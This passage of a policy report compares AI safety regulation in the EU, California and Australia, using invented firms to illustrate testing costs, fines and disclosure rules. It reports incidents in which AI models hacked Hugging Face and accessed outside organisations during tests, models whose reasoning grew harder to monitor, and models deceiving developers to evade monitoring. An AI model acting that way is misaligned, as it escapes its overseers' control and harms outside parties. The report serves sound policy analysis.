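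Another likely reason is that testing helps the people who do it, while the records a framework calls for are mostly useful to others, such as an auditor, a regulator or an engineer's eventual replacement. A company with seven employees and no auditor has few people who would read those records. But an engineer who finds a harmful reply can change a prompt or retrain a classifier the same day. Chai tracked how often users talked about prohibited topics and gave its models a "family friendly score" based on how many pornographic replies they produced. Nomi saved the details of harmful image requests for later red-teaming. Staff at both companies could use these measures to improve the product.

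The way companies answer questions may exaggerate the pattern. "Red-teaming" is such a loose term that almost any provider can truthfully claim to do it. Naming a published framework is riskier, because a regulator can ask about each part of it. Some of the four may have done more governance work than they reported, and some may have done very little testing.

### Which remedies fit which causes

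Since the causes differ, a remedy for one may do nothing for another:

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test conversations and software | Cost of testing | Deciding what to do with the results |
| Short templates for small providers | Lack of skill, poor fit | Lack of interest |
| One set of records that several regulators accept | Overlap and revision | The work of keeping the records |
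| Legal protection for authorised testers | Criminal risk in tests for abuse material | Gaps in tests for every other harm |
| Antitrust guidance | Uncertainty about joint safety work | Pressure to release first |
| Independent checks of whether controls work | Doubts about paperwork | Cost, unless someone else pays |

Ofcom's fictional exercise suggests roughly how much work shared tools could save. If a regulator or charity set the objectives and wrote the scenarios, a company would save 33 of the 143 person-days, or 23%. Software that ran the prompts automatically could save up to another 55 days, bringing the total to about 62%. People would still have to analyse the results, and a public set of prompts would gradually become less useful as developers trained on it.

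Legal protection could also save money if the UK allows specialist organisations to test on behalf of others. Harbour can't afford secure facilities and trained staff for handling abuse material, but it might be able to pay for a test by an organisation that has them. If each company instead needs its own authorisation, with its own fees and conditions, only large developers are likely to apply.

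Independent checks need enough competent checkers. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, considers how the government could support a good market for them. More checkers would help a sceptical founder only if they examined how the founder's app behaves as well as how it keeps its files.

Templates would be the cheapest remedy for most small providers, but the record so far is discouraging. eSafety's self-assessment tool and ISO/IEC's example template save a willing company some work, but do little for one that sees no reason to start. When eSafety, which promotes Safety by Design, questioned the providers of the four companion apps, none reported using it.

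## Does legal force close the gap?

A legal duty gives an unwilling company a reason to act, but lawmakers still have to decide what to require, who checks compliance, and what happens to a company that falls short. The European Union, California and Australia have made these choices differently.

The EU sets broad duties and lets a regulator examine both the company and its models. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with whatever they wrote. Australia names particular harms, such as material that promotes self-harm, and requires services to protect children from them.

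| | European Union | California | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the rules bind | Developers of general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Online services, including companion apps |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a framework and follow it | Keep illegal material off the service and harmful material away from children |
| Who checks | The AI Office, which can test models | The Attorney General, with no routine inspections | eSafety, which can demand proof |
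| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | US$1 million per violation | A$54.6 million |
| In force since | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | December 2024 for the standards, March 2026 for the codes on age-restricted material |
| Record by early December 2026 | Two rounds of questions, no formal investigation | New published frameworks, no known fines | Some changed products, no known fines for chatbots |

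### What the EU can now demand

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect a year before the European Commission could enforce them, and many companies did little in the meantime. Leading developers' disclosures about their training data were still vague in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. In March, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The larger providers were slow even with the training-data summary that the Act requires. This evidence is about transparency, not safety tests, but it suggests that a legal duty without a penalty changes companies' behavior less than lawmakers hope.

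Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had four main powers. It can demand documents (Article 91 of the Act) and evaluate a model, with access to the model itself if necessary (Article 92). It can order a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model (Article 93). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If Alder, the invented frontier developer, has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, its maximum fine is €600 million.

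The power to evaluate a model could make the biggest difference. Alder reported that its model succeeded half the time on hacking challenges that take experts seven hours. With only documents, the AI Office can ask how Alder got that figure, but it needs access to the model to set new challenges and see whether it gets a similar result.

That takes people. The unit responsible had 36 staff when the powers arrived, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and the New York Times later put the AI safety unit at about 40. Around 33 models had passed the Act's computing threshold by the time the EU's Code of Practice came out in 2025, so the unit has roughly one person per model to read reports, follow up incidents and run tests. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according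 to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, and an Oxford professor leads the office's scientific advice, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. Harbour, the invented companion app, could use the second channel if the developer of Model 1 refused to give it the documentation the Act requires.

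National authorities would mostly supervise Harbour's own conduct, because the AI Office supervises an app only if the same company also provides the underlying model, or if the app is part of a very large platform or search engine. Harbour has clear rules to follow. Since 2 August, chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and since 2 December the Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about market surveillance. Some countries may therefore have nobody ready to enforce these rules on a companion app.

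### The first requests for information

Reports give different dates for the AI Office's first formal requests, mostly because they describe different moments in the same round. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers and so was well placed to know, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent them on 24 August. The Commission's statements fit that date. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said on 26 August that it had used its new powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She confirmed this in a LinkedIn post the following weekend, and the Commission announced it to the wider press on 1 September, as AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement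 Targets 30 AI Companies*, says the requests went out on 1 September, but that can't be right if the Commission had already discussed them on 26 August.

A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Euractiv's interview with Virkkunen shows that this figure applies to the questions about copyright, which went to developers that hadn't published the training-data summary or hadn't answered informal enquiries. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. The Commission named none of them, and Virkkunen said that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

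The safety questions covered how a developer stops people, or an AI, from stealing its model, and how much access it gives outside evaluators. The Commission also asked what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release. A company can answer all of these sensible questions by describing its procedures, but it is harder to learn from a letter whether the company follows them.

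A second round went to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, over the incidents in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Virkkunen disclosed it at a summit in Dublin, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called it the first test of the rules. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

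These questions were more pointed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

OpenAI and Anthropic both replied. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

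The Commission may not have the legal power to punish what happened. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The argument that it does is that they reveal a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument would be stronger if one of the models involved had already been on the market. Stan describes one of the two that escaped at OpenAI as a flagship, but a developer may test a flagship for months before selling it.

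If the exemption applies, the EU's rules leave a large gap before release, when developers test their strongest models with the fewest restrictions. Some of the most dangerous behaviour of 2026 happened during this stage. But the exemption exists because a law covering every experiment would also burden university researchers who never intend to release a model.

Some members of the European Parliament think the Commission has been too slow. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face hack from a company blog, though Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a political ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

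### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes how lawmakers narrowed the new bill, including by removing the Attorney General's proposed power to write detailed rules. Instead, the state's Department of Technology can recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

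SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, defined as those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates. Alder qualifies, but Harbour doesn't. The companies behind the four companion apps wouldn't qualify either, unless they had trained their own models above the compute threshold.

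The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that evades control, or a model that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision. A chatbot that encouraged one user to hurt themselves would fall well outside this definition.

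Alder has to publish a framework that explains, among other things:

- how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them
- which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before a release or extensive internal use
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft
- how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use

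SB 53 requires a company to review its framework every year. The company can still make a material change, such as dropping a promise, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. No law of this kind was in force when xAI quietly dropped its promise of outside red-teaming in 2025.

Alder must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the model's intended uses and restrictions, a summary of Alder's risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. Alder may black out trade secrets and security details if it explains why. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

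The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they hacked Hugging Face, so whether California required a report would depend mostly on whether they had deceived OpenAI. Under the EU's Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if nobody gets hurt.

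SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. The company can't punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the Act. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and give each person who reports a problem monthly updates on what the company is doing about it. Employees in other roles have to rely on the state's other whistleblower laws.

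A large developer that breaks these rules, makes false statements about its risks or fails to follow its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine.

SB 53 has the side effect of encouraging vague promises. Because the law holds Alder to its own words, a lawyer who wanted to protect the company would recommend "we may repeat our tests where appropriate" over "we will repeat our hacking tests before every release". The law specifies which subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum for how firm the promises should be.

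*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group campaigns for AI regulation, but the text of the law supports its criticism. The law gives no official a routine right to inspect models and does not require outside audits.

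### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act covers similar companies and also relies on published frameworks. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. It doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

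Illinois's law goes further by covering the development of models as well as their deployment, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese technology site. The main disclosure duties in the American state laws still depend on deployment. Huxiu argues that control over earlier stages comes indirectly, through assessments of internal use and annual third-party audits. SB 53 doesn't require such audits. They would address the complaint about verification if auditors were allowed to test models as well as read files.

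The federal government could override all three laws, but it doesn't appear to have done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework to replace them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. California was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026.

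In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A month-long violation could cost $7.5 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and may be more sympathetic to such a bill, but it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

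### Australia's codes and its new duty of care

Australia's rules apply to the small companies that SB 53 does not cover. The codes that cover AI companions deal with material about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating, pornography and violence. The eSafety Commissioner now puts the maximum penalty at A$54.6 million, about 10% above the figure in its older guidance. It also says it is requiring providers to demonstrate how they meet the codes.

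These rules address what happens to users more directly than a published framework does. If Harbour's Model 5 encourages a 15-year-old to hurt herself, eSafety can ask what Harbour did to prevent it, whatever Harbour has written about its values. But the codes don't set a limit on how often a safeguard may fail, so eSafety has to argue about each company's measures separately.

The new Digital Duty of Care Act makes the duty more general. *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*, an Australian Government consultation paper from earlier in 2026, explains the plan. Services must maintain effective systems to keep users safe and to prevent and address illegal content and content that harms young people. They must assess risks annually and after any significant change, and check whether their measures work. Replacing one language model with another would presumably count as a significant change.

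Under the plan, a service isn't liable for a single harmful message, but frequent harmful messages can be evidence of a breach. This is a sensible rule for generative AI, since no developer can promise that a chatbot will never produce a bad reply. It also makes the failure rate matter legally. Harbour would find it much harder to defend 14 encouraging replies in 200 test conversations than just one.

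The paper also gives eSafety a power that it lacked when it questioned the four companion apps. If eSafety has reasonable grounds to suspect a systemic failure, it can order a company to pay for an independent audit of whether the company's systems are effective. The company can't withhold information as commercially confidential. eSafety will have difficulty finding enough evidence to justify an audit of a small app whose conversations are all private.

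The new Act's maximum fine of 5% of global revenue is much larger for a large developer than the old maximum. If the government keeps to its proposed 12-month transition, the duty will begin in late November 2027. The codes and standards will remain the main tool until then.

### Who decides what "safe" means

Even a regulator with strong powers has to decide what it is checking for. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office enforces definitions it has little control over. Developers decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they present these judgements as technical facts.

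One of her examples concerns how OpenAI scored dangerous abilities in GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model was able to help but unwilling. Suppose that Alder gives its model 100 hacking challenges, and the model solves 40, fails 35 and refuses 25. It scores 40% if refusals count as failures and 65% if they count as successes. If the threshold for stronger safeguards is 50%, Alder needs them only under the second scoring rule.

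OpenAI chose the more cautious rule and disclosed the choice. Martino Lena objects that nothing required OpenAI to identify this as a judgement. Another developer could choose the opposite rule and report a much lower figure, and a reader who compared the two figures would conclude that the second developer's model was less dangerous.

In her second example, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway because it considered the model's alignment the main safeguard. Better science might make it possible to measure more precisely how much harder monitoring had become, but it wouldn't settle how much difficulty is acceptable.

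She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make such choices. Each developer would state what it decided and why, so the regulator could see which companies are unusual and challenge them. She doesn't want the regulator to prescribe the answers, because she thinks fixed safety standards are too optimistic while the technology changes so fast.

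The most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. An open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, which Uuk summarises, therefore asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, offers the best defence of the Californian approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but people may get hurt if they wait. Developers hold most of the technical knowledge, so SB 53 lets them design their own precautions and makes them publish the evidence, which lawmakers can then use to write better rules. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Newsom's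 request after he vetoed SB 1047.

One Carnegie report co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also led work on the 2025 report and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works for the state office that receives the incident reports. The Carnegie report nonetheless argues that California needs to go beyond SB 53 by building a stronger system for evaluating models and making sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

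The argument for publishing first has some merit. Before companies published frameworks, nobody could have shown that their biological thresholds differed or that none set a numerical limit on how often safeguards may fail. A legislator who wanted firmer rules could now start with those gaps.

But disclosure produces useful evidence only if the results are comparable and somebody checks them. If Alder counts refusals as successes and a rival counts them as failures, their reports could mislead a lawmaker who reads both. Martino Lena's criticism therefore weakens the case for publishing first more than the case for regulation. California could easily fix part of the problem by specifying how companies must report a few results, without setting a standard for which results are good enough.

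The state has not yet published its own evidence. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised summaries of incidents, and the Department of Technology will begin making annual recommendations. If those reports contain little information and the legislature does not change the definitions for several years, "publish first" will become the permanent rule.

Australia's rules name the harms, so they seem to avoid this criticism, although industry associations drafted the codes. eSafety had to approve the codes before they became binding, which gave it a veto that the AI Office doesn't have over Alder's thresholds.

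### What companies have changed so far

By early December 2026, the EU had been able to enforce its rules for four months, Australia's codes on age-restricted material had applied for nine months, and SB 53 had applied for eleven months. The clearest effect so far has been on documents, such as OpenAI's second framework and the fuller frameworks that leading developers published as the deadlines approached. OpenAI and Anthropic also answered questions from the Commission that went beyond what they had volunteered.

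This is progress, because outsiders can now hold a company to more than before, but it doesn't show that any model became safer. OpenAI tightened its containment after security failures. The prospect of fines may have encouraged it, but the company would have had good reasons to act even without an AI law. The Commission has asked both developers how they changed their practices after the incidents, but it hasn't published the answers.

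There is better evidence of product changes in Australia, where Character.AI closed its chats to under-18s and Chai ended free access. Chai acted just before the codes took effect, which suggests that the law influenced its decision. These changes are easier to verify than anything in a frontier framework, since a researcher can open the app and try to sign up as a 14-year-old.

They also restrict access more than they improve the product. A paywall does little to protect an adult in crisis who pays for Chai. Neither Chai nor Nomi has published figures on how many harmful messages its improved safeguards still miss.

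Chub AI left Australia, which can be the cheapest response for a small company. Suppose that Harbour earns A$2 million a year, and 4% of it, or A$80,000, comes from Australia. Testing its six models every quarter would take more than one full-time employee and probably cost more than that revenue. The maximum fine under the codes is 27 times Harbour's annual revenue. A court is unlikely to impose it on so small a company, but Harbour's founder may not want to take the risk. The founder can avoid both the testing and the fine by blocking Australian internet addresses.

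A withdrawal protects some people, mainly children who wouldn't know how to get round the block, but the service continues unchanged elsewhere. A regulator that judged its success by the services left in its own market would count Chub AI's departure as an improvement, even if the company never added any filters.
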